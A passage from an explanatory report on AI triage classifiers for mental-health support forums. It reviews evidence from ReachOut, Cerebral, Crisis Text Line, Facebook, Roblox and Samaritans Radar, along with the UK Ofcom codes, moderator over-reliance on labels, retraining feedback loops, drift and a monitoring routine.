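Language models also corrected members' typing errors and sometimes produced phrases that were not in the post. An unnoticed correction could do harm if it turned "I cant keep safe" into "I can keep safe". Most teams matched the output back to the original to catch such changes. A forum's software can do the same and drop any highlight that does not appear word for word in the post.

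The organisers gave the teams the expert's risk level, which a live system would not have. On a forum, the model would be explaining a label that might be wrong. Long posts usually contain both worrying and reassuring phrases, so a model could find convincing evidence for a false alarm or for leaving a crisis post labelled green.

The evidence that explanations save time is mixed. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested professional social media moderators with the post alone, with a general policy text and with specific tags. The policy text made no significant difference to speed for 52% of the moderators. Those it slowed down tended to have seen it first or last, so task order may have played a part. The specific tags made moderators faster. For a support forum, this suggests that a tag such as "says they can't stay safe tonight" is likely to help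 more than a paragraph defining the crisis label. However, the moderators were judging hate speech, and the researchers did not expect explanations to improve professionals' accuracy.

Software can also alter posts to spare moderators some of the harmful wording. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes an experiment in which software hid the target of hateful comments or paraphrased the offensive parts. Average accuracy was 0.79 with the original comments and between 0.75 and 0.80 with the altered ones, and the differences were not significant. The group that read paraphrases took longer. Paraphrasing is riskier with posts about distress, because the label may depend on a small word that the paraphrase could drop. It would be safer to warn moderators about a distressing post and let them open it when they choose or pass it to a colleague.

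### Messages in their thread

Moderators need to see the thread as well as the score and highlights, because the urgency of a post such as "still the same, thanks anyway" depends on what the member wrote earlier.

*CST* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a tool that scores each message, ranks whole discussions and then chooses a few messages from each for the moderator to read. Reading strictly by score can waste time, because the highest-scoring messages often repeat the same insult. The tool therefore groups related messages and takes one from each group in turn. It keeps the original wording and links every message to its place in the thread.

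When it selected three messages from each of 20 discussions, this method found 58 harmful messages on average, slightly more than the 55 found when the same tool chose by score alone. When the tool selected up to ten messages from every discussion, it found 34% of all the harmful messages, about three percentage points more than when it chose by score.

The more important result came from a study in which human reviewers used both the grouped messages and a reference display. They saw different discussions of similar difficulty in each, and the order varied. With the grouped messages, they needed at least 27.3% less time, made the right decision at least 94.7% of the time and found the source message in at least 97.3% of attempts. They missed at most 5.3% of the risky cases.

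The study is encouraging for moderators who read long threads, but it covered abusive, hateful and scam messages in controlled exercises, without the pressures of a live shift. Wang and colleagues do not say how many reviewers took part. They also give no accuracy figure for the reference display, so it is unclear whether the faster reviewers made more mistakes. A miss rate of 5.3% would mean overlooking about one crisis in 19, which may or may not be better than a forum's moderators already do.

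A support forum would probably need to group messages differently, because abuse often involves several people repeating the same attack, whereas a crisis usually concerns one person who may post in several threads. Grouping the list by member would let a moderator read all of that person's recent posts together and leave more room on the list for others. Each entry could also show the previous post in the thread, how long the member has waited and any earlier red or crisis label. No study here has tested such a display for posts about distress.

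### Tools that a small community can run

A small forum may not need a classifier at first. A list of unanswered posts, oldest first, needs no training data, and a button for reporting urgent posts needs little programming. If moderators are busy only half the time, ranking the posts saves a few minutes, while an alert to the on-call moderator's phone could save hours at night.

| Option | What the forum needs | Main weakness |
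|---|---|---|
| Unanswered list and report button | A small change to the forum software | Finds a crisis only when somebody reads the post |
| Word-count classifier | Labelled posts and an ordinary computer | Misses rare wording and context |
| Classifier on top of a fixed language model, as in CST | Labelled posts and an ordinary computer | Has had no test on posts about distress |
| Prompted commercial model | Written criteria and a small budget | Sends members' posts to another company |

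Milne and colleagues trained ReachOut's classifier with scikit-learn, a free programming library, so a volunteer with some experience could build something similar. CST, which is newer, needs less than 1 GB of memory and no graphics processor. It uses a fixed multilingual model to represent the meaning of each message, then passes that to a simple classifier along with the message's runs of two to five characters, which help with misspellings. On four processor threads, CST handled 8,028 messages in just over two minutes. At that rate, the 1,063 posts of ReachOut's busiest week would take about 17 seconds. Wang and colleagues say they will release the code.

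CST learned from labels for abuse, hate and scams, so a forum that wanted to use it to find people in distress would have to train the classifier on its own labels. Even for abuse, CST does worse on a new site. On game chat, its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks harmful messages above the others, was 0.887 when its training data included game chat and 0.633 when it did not.

The forum would also have to lower the threshold. Wang and colleagues chose one that maximises macro-F1, and with it the tool missed 563 of the 1,960 abusive messages in one test set. A miss rate of 29% may be tolerable for insults but would be far too high for crises. The forum should set its own threshold according to how much worse it considers a missed crisis than a false alarm.

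Prompting a commercial model requires no training, and in Krishnan's test it cost about a dollar per thousand posts. But it sends the posts to an outside company, which members who write about abuse at home may not expect. Chim and colleagues barred competitors from sending the Reddit posts to outside companies' models. A forum that cannot run a model itself should at least tell members where their posts go and agree with the supplier on how long it keeps them.

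### What the UK codes say about prioritising

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites where users share content to protect people from illegal material. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and a provider that follows them counts as having met the duties the codes cover. Providers can choose other measures if they record how these meet the duties.

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft that combines the existing codes with amendments not yet in force, recommends that some services prepare and apply a policy on which content to review first. The policy should take account of at least three things:

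- how to keep down the number of UK users who come across an illegal item
- how severe the harm could be, including harm to children
- how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted organisation has reported it

The recommendation covers only large services and "multi-risk" ones, which are at risk of several kinds of illegal harm. An earlier consultation draft defined a large service as one with more than 7 million UK users a month, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Most support forums are far smaller, though a small forum could still count as multi-risk. Large and multi-risk services should also set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation, provide enough staff to meet them and give volunteer moderators the materials they need. Services of every size should have a way to review suspected illegal content and take it down quickly.

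These recommendations only partly match what a support forum does. A member who writes that they want to die has broken no law and needs a reply. If another member urges them to go ahead, that person may have committed an offence, and their post has to come down. According to Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026), the government made encouraging or assisting serious self-harm a priority offence in December 2025, and Ofcom now treats suicide and self-harm as a single kind of illegal harm. A triage classifier trained to recognise distress could easily rank a post encouraging suicide low, because its author isn't distressed. A forum needs to train its classifier to recognise both kinds of post and give moderators a different rule for each.

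Ranking crisis posts by the first factor in Ofcom's list can put them in the wrong order. An illegal video deserves quick review if thousands of people are watching it, but a crisis post in a thread that nobody else is reading may be more urgent than one in a busy thread, because no other member is there to answer.

Ofcom does not currently recommend that services use software to find posts about suicide. It proposed automated detection of illegal suicide content in 2025 but did not include it in the decisions it announced on 16 November 2026. In those decisions, published in *Online Safety* (2026), Ofcom recommends automated detection for images of child sexual abuse and for terrorism content. It plans to consult on a wider range of harms in spring 2027. The minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), explains that the new measures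 face 40 days of scrutiny and take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they cannot apply before January 2027.

Under the codes, services that match uploads against known images of child abuse should balance precision against recall, write down how they chose the balance and review it at least every six months. A forum not covered by this rule could usefully keep the same kind of record for its triage threshold, including the cost ratio, the people who agreed to it and the number of posts that moderators could read in a shift.

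## What happened when moderators used triage

After ReachOut gave its moderators a triage classifier and trained them to use it, they replied to crisis posts about five times as fast as before. Milne and colleagues, who built the system, compared three periods on the live forum:

- the 1,478 days before launch, from July 2012 to August 2016
- an informal launch of 114 days, when the tool was on the moderators' screens but nobody had told them how to use it
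- the 323 days after a formal launch in November 2016, which began with a detailed training session

For each label, they calculated the share of members' posts that a moderator replied to and the median time to the first reply.

| Label | Time before | Time, informal launch | Time after training | Answered before | Answered, informal launch | Answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
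| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min | 76% | 65% | 80% |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min | 65% | 60% | 77% |
| Green | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min | 34% | 22% | 44% |

Between the first and last periods, the median wait fell by 80% for crisis and red posts, 77% for amber and 12% for green. Waits also became more predictable. The range covering the middle half of crisis reply times narrowed from 7 hours 24 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes after training.

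Reply rates changed much less, partly because moderators already answered the most serious posts most often. During the informal launch, reply rates fell for every label except crisis. Milne and colleagues suggest that moderators were struggling to use an unfamiliar tool without guidance. The forum was also receiving about 89 posts a day by then, twice its earlier average.

For every label, moderators answered a larger share of posts after training than before launch. They answered 77% of amber posts after training (5,322 of 6,955). Milne and colleagues report a lasting drop to 60%, but they seem to have divided by the 8,835 amber posts from before launch. They attribute the drop to moderators leaving amber posts to the community, as the training had asked. The corrected figure suggests that moderators did not hold back much. Half of their replies to amber posts came within 30 minutes, almost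 as fast as their replies to red ones.

### Triage or more moderators

The study had no comparison group of moderators working without the tool during the same months, so other changes at ReachOut could also have shortened the waits. For example, the formal launch coincided with an influx of new volunteers. Daily averages calculated from the study's counts show that moderators were doing more by then.

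| | Before launch | Informal launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' posts per day | 43 | 89 | 97 |
| Posts per day that a moderator answered | 17 | 28 | 53 |
| Share of all posts answered | 41% | 31% | 54% |
| Share of posts flagged | 20% | 23% | 30% |

Ranking posts may save moderators some searching, but they still have to write the replies, so it is hard to believe that ranking alone let them answer three times as many posts a day. Much of the increase must have come from more moderators or longer hours.

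Milne and colleagues reply that most of the improvement came before the new volunteers arrived. The median for crisis posts fell by 96 minutes at the informal launch and by only 18 more after training. This is a good argument that the volunteers were not the main cause, but the median from before the launch covers four years. If replies had already been speeding up by the middle of 2016, part of the 96-minute drop would have happened before triage.

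Green posts can serve as a rough control group, because extra moderators should speed up replies to every kind of post, whereas a ranking should mainly help the flagged ones. Over the whole study, the median reply time fell by 12% for green posts and by 77% to 80% for the other labels. The comparison is imperfect because triage may have drawn moderators away from green posts while the volunteers sped those replies up. Still, reply times for flagged posts fell so much more that triage probably helped, though how much of the 80% drop it explains is unknown.

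The baseline period may also have included some triage. In March 2016, more than four months before the study's launch date, the University of Sydney's *Online mental health support groups get new assistant* (2016) announced a tool called Moderator Assistant and quoted a ReachOut moderator who said it made the work easier. ReachOut's *Moderation tool boosts efficiency of mental health forums* (2016) described the tool as already available. The tool classified and prioritised high-risk posts and gave moderators a private chat for agreeing on replies. If moderators were using it by March 2016, about 9% of the days before launch included some form of triage, and the study would slightly understate the benefit.

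### What the regressions add

Milne and colleagues used regressions to account for how busy the forum was. For each post, they counted the active members and moderators in each hour from two hours before it to three hours after. For every label, the number of moderators active when a member posted was the best predictor of a fast reply. On a common scale, its effect for crisis posts was −0.34, compared with −0.17 for the study period. The gap was wider for the other labels.

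Part of that result is circular, because replying to a post makes a moderator active. Milne and colleagues acknowledge this and think the regressions may overstate the effect of moderator numbers and understate the effect of triage.

The paper's abstract and results are also inconsistent about crisis posts. According to the abstract, triage made no significant contribution to faster crisis replies after accounting for forum activity. In the results, however, the study period does make a significant contribution (P = 0.001, against a threshold of 0.004). The difference between the years before launch and the months after training is also significant. Only the comparison with the informal launch falls short (P = 0.007), and that period had just 30 answered crisis posts. The abstract may reflect that one comparison, or the separate finding that triage did not change the share of crisis posts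 answered. The results section is the better guide, though "period" covers everything that changed between the dates, including the volunteers.

The regression result for amber posts is also easy to misread. Milne and colleagues write that these posts were 1.8 times more likely to get a reply after training, but 1.8 is an odds ratio. It can't be a ratio of reply rates, because 1.8 times the earlier rate of 65% is more than 100%. An odds ratio of 1.8 raises a 65% reply rate to about 77%, which matches the share calculated from the study's counts.

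### Posts that the medians leave out

The reply times cover only posts that a moderator answered, so the median can fall because moderators stop answering the posts they used to reach last. This could have happened with red posts during the informal launch, when the share answered fell by ten percentage points. If all the lost replies were the slowest ones, and the logarithms of the reply times followed a bell curve, the median would have fallen from 2 hours 10 minutes to about an hour and a half without moderators answering any post faster. It fell to 42 minutes, so unanswered posts can explain only part of the drop. After training they explain none of it, because moderators were answering more red posts than before launch.

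The share of crisis posts answered hardly changed, so it does not explain the faster median. But the median makes the service seem faster than it was. After training, moderators left 59 of the 320 crisis posts without a reply, and a quarter of their replies took at least 76 minutes. Nearly four in ten crisis posts therefore waited at least 76 minutes for a moderator's reply or never got one. Some of the people who wrote them may have had help from a trainee, another member or a private email from staff, which the study did not count.

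The classifier assigned the labels, so the study shows how fast moderators answered posts labelled as crises, some of which were false alarms. Real crises labelled green are counted in the green row of the table, where 56% of posts got no reply from a moderator even after training. If moderators relied on the to-do list and read fewer of the other posts, members whose crises were labelled green may have waited longer than they would have without triage, and the study could not have detected this.

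Milne and colleagues also do not explain why the share of flagged posts rose from 20% to 30%. Members may have been writing about more serious problems, or the classifier may have started flagging milder posts. Before launch, moderators who answered green posts did so in 38 minutes, compared with more than two hours for amber posts. If some posts that would once have been green were now amber, the median response time for amber posts would fall even if moderators worked as before. The problem is smaller for red posts, whose share rose only from 5.4% to 6.9%.

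The largest gap in the evidence is members' wellbeing. Milne and colleagues did not measure whether members felt safer or better supported, and they recommend that future studies survey members before and after launch. ReachOut has since closed the forum, so this is no longer possible there.

### Triage on other support forums

ReachOut kept using triage well after the field study, and other Australian forums adopted it. *Moderating Mental Health* (McCosker, 2022) drew on interviews and workshops with seven moderators and managers from three non-profit organisations, each with its own classifier that sorted posts into green, amber, red and crisis. *Mental Health & the Digital Care Assemblage* (McCosker, Farmer and Kamstra, 2023), which apparently describes the same project, names the three as ReachOut, SANE Australia and Beyond Blue, and dates the research to 2021 and 2022.

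The moderators described their purpose as helping members learn from each other and become more resilient, but their daily routines centred on the posts the software marked as risky. McCosker argues that classifiers should also look for signs of strength. ReachOut's figures are somewhat reassuring, since moderators answered a larger share of green posts after training than before, though the new volunteers may explain the increase.

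Interviews with 35 people who used the forums show why a quick intervention is not always welcome. One member became reluctant to post after a moderator's warning about possible legal issues. Another was upset when staff removed a post, but came to appreciate the practice because staff emailed her to explain and usually changed only a word or two. Both members objected to what moderators did after reading a post, so a better classifier would not have helped.

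Addiction forums have also used triage. *Detecting Recovery Problems Just in Time* describes a classifier that a live mobile platform used to show moderators which members had urgent recovery problems. The interface could also let moderators dispute a label, which would supply new training examples.

### Faster queues at Cerebral and Crisis Text Line

The telehealth company Cerebral reported a much larger improvement than ReachOut. Every ten minutes, its software collected patients' new messages and posted the likely crises to a workplace chat channel, where crisis specialists marked each alert as right or wrong. In October 2022 the system handled 102,471 messages. Swaminathan and colleagues found that the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's mark was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system was introduced, responses to chat messages had taken more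 than nine hours on average, according to an internal analysis.

The two figures measure different things. The later one is a median, covers only messages that the software flagged, and stops when a specialist judges the alert, which may be before anyone contacts the patient. The earlier one is an average and seems to cover chat messages in general. A few very long waits can pull an average far above the median. Before launch, ReachOut's median reply time for crisis messages was 2 hours 23 minutes, and if the logarithms of the reply times followed a bell curve, the average would have been about 12 hours. Cerebral's earlier typical wait may therefore have been much shorter than nine hours, though probably still longer than 13 minutes.

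The software caused most of the remaining delay. Messages took 8 to 11 minutes to appear in the channel, and specialists usually judged them within a minute. Running the program more often would save more time than asking staff to hurry. Specialists could keep up with the alerts, which came to about 25 a day, a third of them false. Unflagged messages still went through the company's ordinary review, so staff had a second chance to notice a patient the software had missed.

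When Crisis Text Line, an American service, opened in 2013, it moved people to the front of the queue if their first messages contained any of 50 words that staff had chosen largely by instinct. *Crisis Text Line's Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) describes the model that replaced the list. The model learned from the opening messages of people whom counsellors had judged to be at high risk after a full conversation. On 45,000 new conversations, it raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

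The 13% reduction in misses is relative, so the miss rate fell by less than 13 percentage points. If the list had missed 30% of people at imminent risk, the new model would have missed about 26%. The service did not publish the list's miss rate, so readers cannot tell how many people the new model still missed.

Waiting times also fell. Swaminathan and colleagues cite the service's own research, in which machine learning cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The slowest quarter had waited more than 35 minutes, and that threshold fell to 11. On 1 December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought a record number of texters, and Crisis Text Line reports that a counsellor replied within 20 seconds to one who had already attempted suicide. Ranking should help most during a surge like this, but this is a single case chosen by the service.

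Counsellors on a text line aim to speak to everyone in the queue, so a person whom the model ranks too low waits longer but still gets an answer if they stay. On ReachOut's forum, by contrast, the classifier's label affected whether a moderator replied at all.

### Facebook's welfare checks

Facebook measured its suicide-prevention system by how often it led to a wellness check, in which emergency responders visit someone who may be in danger. Software found posts and ranked reports, and trained reviewers decided what to do. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported more than 100 checks in a month from posts the software had found. By September 2018, Facebook put the total at over 1,000. Two months later, *MPR News' Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) quoted Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, as saying there had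 been 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day. Either the rate rose steeply or the two totals count different things.

These counts don't measure how many of the people were in danger, whether the visits helped, or how many others the system missed. A police visit can be frightening, so more checks are not necessarily better.

Rosen also wrote that reports the software had accelerated reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. The software may not account for the whole difference, because it accelerated the most worrying reports, which reviewers would probably have escalated faster anyway. A fair test would compare equally worrying reports with and without the acceleration.

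According to Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018), comments such as "Tell me where you are" were typical of posts by people in imminent danger, so the classifier used comments as well as the post itself. This helps reviewers reach people whose friends are already worried, but it helps less when nobody has replied to the post.

Facebook's most useful lesson for a forum is how to reduce false alarms. An early version of its system raised so many that reviewers could not use it as a filter, because people often use the language of suicide to exaggerate about homework or work. The team got better results when it took its non-suicidal training examples from posts that users had reported as suicidal and reviewers had judged harmless, rather than from ordinary posts, because the reported posts were easier to confuse with real cases. A forum can collect similar examples if its software records the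 alerts that moderators reject.

In 2021 Facebook marked its descriptions of the system as possibly outdated. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page still describes trained staff who review users' reports and alert emergency services when they believe someone is at imminent risk.

### Roblox and the next queue

Roblox's Sentinel, which looks for signs of grooming, has run since late 2024. In the first half of 2025, it accounted for 35% of the child-endangerment cases the company detected, often before any user had complained. In those six months, it led to about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, fewer than seven a day from more than six billion daily messages. Roblox published no miss rate and no count of the false alarms its analysts had to read.

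Better detection moves the queue to the people who receive the reports. In an April 2026 letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Roblox (2026) acknowledged that its improved systems were producing more reports for law enforcement to review, and that extra information without context could overload investigators. Some reports listed several children without making clear which one was the victim. At a workshop that month, staff from both organisations went through old reports together to find out what investigators needed, and Roblox then began labelling some of its chat reports as informational. A support forum that passes cases to a child-protection service could review old reports with that service in the same way.

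The letter also gives a rare outside check on missed cases. The public had reported more cases of sadistic online exploitation on Roblox, in which abusers coerce children into harming or degrading themselves, than the company had. Roblox objected that it could not look into individual cases because the centre had supplied only totals, and that some abuse might appear on its platform only as an invitation to talk elsewhere. Both points are reasonable, but the gap still suggests that the company's count may be incomplete. ReachOut's field study had no such independent count.

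### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, the British suicide-prevention charity, tried a very different arrangement in 2014. Anyone could sign up to Samaritans Radar, which searched the tweets of the people they followed for a list of worrying words and phrases. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. At the launch on 29 October, Samaritans (2014) called it an online safety net. The charity suspended it on 7 November and closed it permanently the following March.

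The app searched people's tweets without their consent or knowledge. According to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014), it monitored some 1.64 million accounts for about 3,000 subscribers. Samaritans later listed the objections that led to the app's suspension. People with mental health problems feared that they would have to censor themselves on a site where they had found support, and critics pointed out that a bully could subscribe as easily as a friend.

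The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, wrote to the charity that December. *Information Rights and Wrongs' ICO* (2015), a post on an information law blog, reproduces the letter. The regulator rejected the charity's argument that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It said that organisations must use even public information fairly, and that an email from Samaritans suggesting someone was struggling meant more than the tweet alone. It concluded that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and was unlikely to comply with the law. The regulator also noted that most of the app's testers had some connection with the project, and that the charity had not completed a full privacy assessment.

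Radar's accuracy was poor. The letter cites media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, or 24 false alarms for each real one. The regulator did not verify that figure, but a keyword list would probably flag song lyrics and jokes. The bigger problem was who received the alerts. At ReachOut, a trained moderator could dismiss a false alarm after a few seconds of reading, without the member knowing. Radar could send a false alarm to an acquaintance, an employer or a former partner, saying that somebody might be in trouble. Even a correct alert could do harm if it reached the wrong person, who had no training or duty to respond.

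A more recent service also notifies people outside the organisation, but avoids most of these faults. *OpenAI's Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a 2026 feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a contact, who must accept the role. If software detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. Trained staff then review the case before any alert goes out. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. That may be reasonable for a second line of support, but ReachOut's moderators, once trained, typically replied to a crisis post in half that time.

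## Keeping the system and its users reliable after launch

Some failures appear only after moderators have worked with a classifier for weeks or months. Moderators may stop opening posts marked green, the forum may retrain the classifier on labels that repeat its old mistakes, and members may start writing about different topics in different words.

### Over-reliance

Milne and colleagues warned that moderators who come to rely on a ranking "may neglect to look elsewhere" for urgent posts, so triage could make them more likely to overlook a crisis. Their field study did not measure this effect, and its reply counts can't show whether it occurred, because they don't include posts that moderators opened without replying. A forum could use its logs to track what share of green posts a moderator opens and whether that share shrinks in the months after launch.

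The closest experiment comes from medicine. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), 259 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients and chose treatments. Their accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when they saw wrong predictions, and 64% when the software withheld its doubtful predictions. But when clinicians knew that the software had withheld a prediction, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant there was nothing to find. The effect on moderators could be stronger, because a green label is openly reassuring and because moderators can skip a post altogether, whereas the clinicians had to assess every patient.

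Radiologists may face the same problem when software reorders their scans. The review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) left open whether radiologists would read the remaining scans differently once they knew that flagged ones came first. In mammography, software meant to help radiologists read images had lowered their sensitivity, so they caught fewer cancers.

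Moderators can also accept a wrong label on a post they do read. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people a simulated social media feed containing two illegal posts and asked them to report each under the right section of German criminal law. A third worked without AI, another third saw one suggested section with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several sections. For both groups with AI help, the software was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

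| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

Chance could explain the 5-point lead in the first row but not the 28-point gap in the second. If both differences are taken at face value, a single suggestion gives better results only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Four-level classifiers have generally scored below that.

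Plausible errors did the most harm. People were much better at resisting a suggestion unrelated to the post than one that named a closely related law. A support forum moderator who reads "I can't keep myself safe" will probably notice that a green label is wrong, but an amber label might persuade them to wait for other members to reply.

Experienced moderators may be less easily misled by wrong tags. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tags made 25 Snapchat moderators 7.4% faster and did not significantly lower their accuracy, even on hateful posts that the researchers had deliberately tagged wrongly. However, about 90% of the posts in that test broke the rules, so it could not show whether moderators overlook rare harmful posts in a mostly harmless stream.

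Good suggestions can also correct people's biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants. Those who worked alone tended to side with the more powerful party, for example when it threatened a penalty or offered compensation. Suggestions labelled as AI weakened four such biases and removed one, but they also introduced a new one and strengthened another. The researchers based the suggestions on real moderators' judgements, so the experiment shows what a very good assistant might do.

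### Rare posts are easy to overlook

Asking moderators to read the green posts as well does not fully solve the problem, because people often miss things they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images. Urgent posts probably make up far less than 10% of the posts a classifier marks green.

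Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly raised the miss rate. If each person is more likely to miss a target than to see it, a majority will usually miss it too. A forum that has two people check the same posts should therefore treat a post as urgent if either of them does. Two readers who each catch 49% of urgent posts would together catch 74% if their misses were independent. The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to overlook the same difficult cases.

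Researchers have also found this effect among newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening, but it does not appear in every task. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the images, and 62% when they made up 90%, so they did worse on the type they saw most. After a long run of identical answers, participants seemed to doubt themselves and switched to the wrong answer.

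Epping's students knew how rare the cancerous cells were, whereas Pesenti's participants did not know the proportions and may have expected an even split. Moderators know that crises are rare, so they are probably more like Epping's students, although both experiments used images, not text.

Feedback can reduce the misses. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, who were shown the correct answer after labelling a third of the images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images without feedback. When they appeared in half of the feedback images instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. That is a good tradeoff for somebody checking green posts, where a false alarm leads to a second look.

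### Training on the classifier's own choices

Altszyler and colleagues suggested that a classifier should keep learning from moderators' labels to stay up to date, but moderators correct only the posts they read.

Suppose 100 urgent posts arrive in a month. 80 describe the danger in plain words, and 20 use a code such as "bad weather". The classifier lists 90% of the plain posts and 10% of the coded ones for moderators, who read only the listed posts. The forum stores every unread post as green.

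| | Plain wording | Coded wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Listed, read and stored as urgent | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Unread and stored as green | 8 | 18 | 26 |

The old classifier may not have learned what "bad weather" meant. The retrained one is trained on 18 coded posts marked green and 2 marked urgent, so it learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a harmless post. Testing against the stored labels also inflates its results. By those labels, the old classifier caught all 74 urgent posts, although its true recall was 74%. Leaving unread posts out of the training set would avoid teaching the classifier that the phrase is harmless, but coded posts would still make up less than 3% of the urgent examples instead of 20%.

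Reading a random tenth of the unlisted posts would turn up about one of the missed plain posts and two of the coded ones. Each sampled post represents ten, so developers can count it ten times in training to restore the true mix on average. With so few finds, the result varies a lot, and in 15% of months the sample would contain no coded posts, so the forum should combine several months. Posts that members flag are useful extra examples, but developers should not count them ten times because members do not choose them at random.

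Even when moderators read every post, their labels can also repeat the classifier's mistakes if they see its answer first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 people to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations. When annotators worked alone, their majority labels included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When others saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 of 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

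Expertise did not prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), agreement between expert annotators and a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when the experts saw its suggestions. Some of that increase may be real improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of something they missed. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators made their own judgement before seeing the model's, so the researchers could see where the two disagreed. In several cases the model had found something the person had overlooked. A forum can use the same order whenever it collects labels for training or testing.

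Retraining alone will not correct biased labels. In Epping's second experiment, when the feedback images were mostly harmless, labels combined from nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and models trained on those labels missed 24%.

### Drift

A classifier can also get worse while its code and training data stay the same. Howard and colleagues warned against assuming that their ReachOut results would hold far into the future, because a forum's members, topics and language change. They called for ongoing checks on any system in use.

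Altszyler's data give some idea of how fast this happens. The team took the 3,000 most common words and word pairs from the training posts, which members had written up to June 2016. Almost a quarter of them (726) were rare in posts from August 2016 to March 2017. Some had probably never been common, since a phrase that one member repeats can look frequent in a sample of 1,188 posts. But the count also leaves out new words members had started using.

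The drop in the team's scores on the later posts does not measure drift either, because overfitting and the test set's large share of crises could also have caused it. To isolate drift, a forum has to run one unchanged classifier on ordinary posts from successive periods and have people label those posts without seeing the classifier's answers.

Detecting a drop in the classifier's recall takes time when crises are rare. On a forum with one crisis a day, about 30 occur in a month. If recall is 80%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for one month of data and 8 for three months, even if people find every missed crisis. A drop from 80% to 70% in a single month could easily be chance, so quarterly figures are more useful.

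The precision of the alerts is easier to measure, but it can mislead. If the share of posts that involve a crisis doubled from 1% to 2%, the precision of a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would rise from 29% to 45%, although the classifier had not improved. If members adopt a new code for self-harm, recall falls but precision may not change, because the missed posts never appear among the alerts.

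A forum can get an earlier warning by tracking the weekly share of posts with each label and the share of words that never appeared in the training set. These figures do not show the cause of a change, such as the rise in flagged posts at ReachOut, so somebody still has to read a sample of the posts.

The right fix depends on what changed. For new vocabulary, developers can continue a language model's pretraining on recent posts, as Howard and colleagues did with older posts, or add the terms to a glossary. If the forum has changed its rules on which posts need a reply, people must relabel the old posts or, with a prompted model, the forum has to rewrite the criteria in the prompt.

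### Distressing posts one after another

Ranking groups a forum's distressing posts together, though it doesn't add any. Given the mix of labels that ReachOut's classifier assigned after moderator training, a moderator reading posts in order of arrival would see a red or crisis post about once in every 13. One starting at the top of a full day's ranked list would read about eight in a row, then 21 amber posts. A moderator who works only from the list also misses most of the cheerful conversations that used to be part of the job.

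Larger platforms also rely on people for this reading. According to a 2024 transparency report cited in *HateBuffer*, software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech on X.

Spacing out the distressing posts takes little extra time. If a moderator opens one ordinary post after every three flagged ones, a day's list of 29 grows by nine. At 20 seconds each, the extra posts add three minutes to the day and delay the last of the eight urgent posts by about 40 seconds. Moderators can judge whether this makes the work easier to bear. If a moderator is handling an escalation, a colleague should take over the rest of the list, and nobody should have to start on another crisis straight after finishing one.

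The forum can also count how many red and crisis posts each moderator opens. An average of eight a day for the team can hide the fact that one volunteer reads most of them because the evening shift is short-staffed.

### A monitoring routine

A forum of ReachOut's size could run these checks without extra staff.

| Check | When | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled batch of random green posts | Ten posts a day | Missed posts |
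| Share of green posts that a moderator opened | Monthly | Over-reliance |
| Members' flags compared with the classifier's labels | Monthly | Misses that moderators overlook too |
| Share of posts with each label, and of unfamiliar words | Weekly | Drift or a technical fault |
| Red and crisis posts opened by each moderator | Weekly | Uneven exposure |
| Log of misses | At every miss | Causes that keep coming back |
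| Full retest on newly labelled posts | Quarterly and after every change | Lost accuracy |

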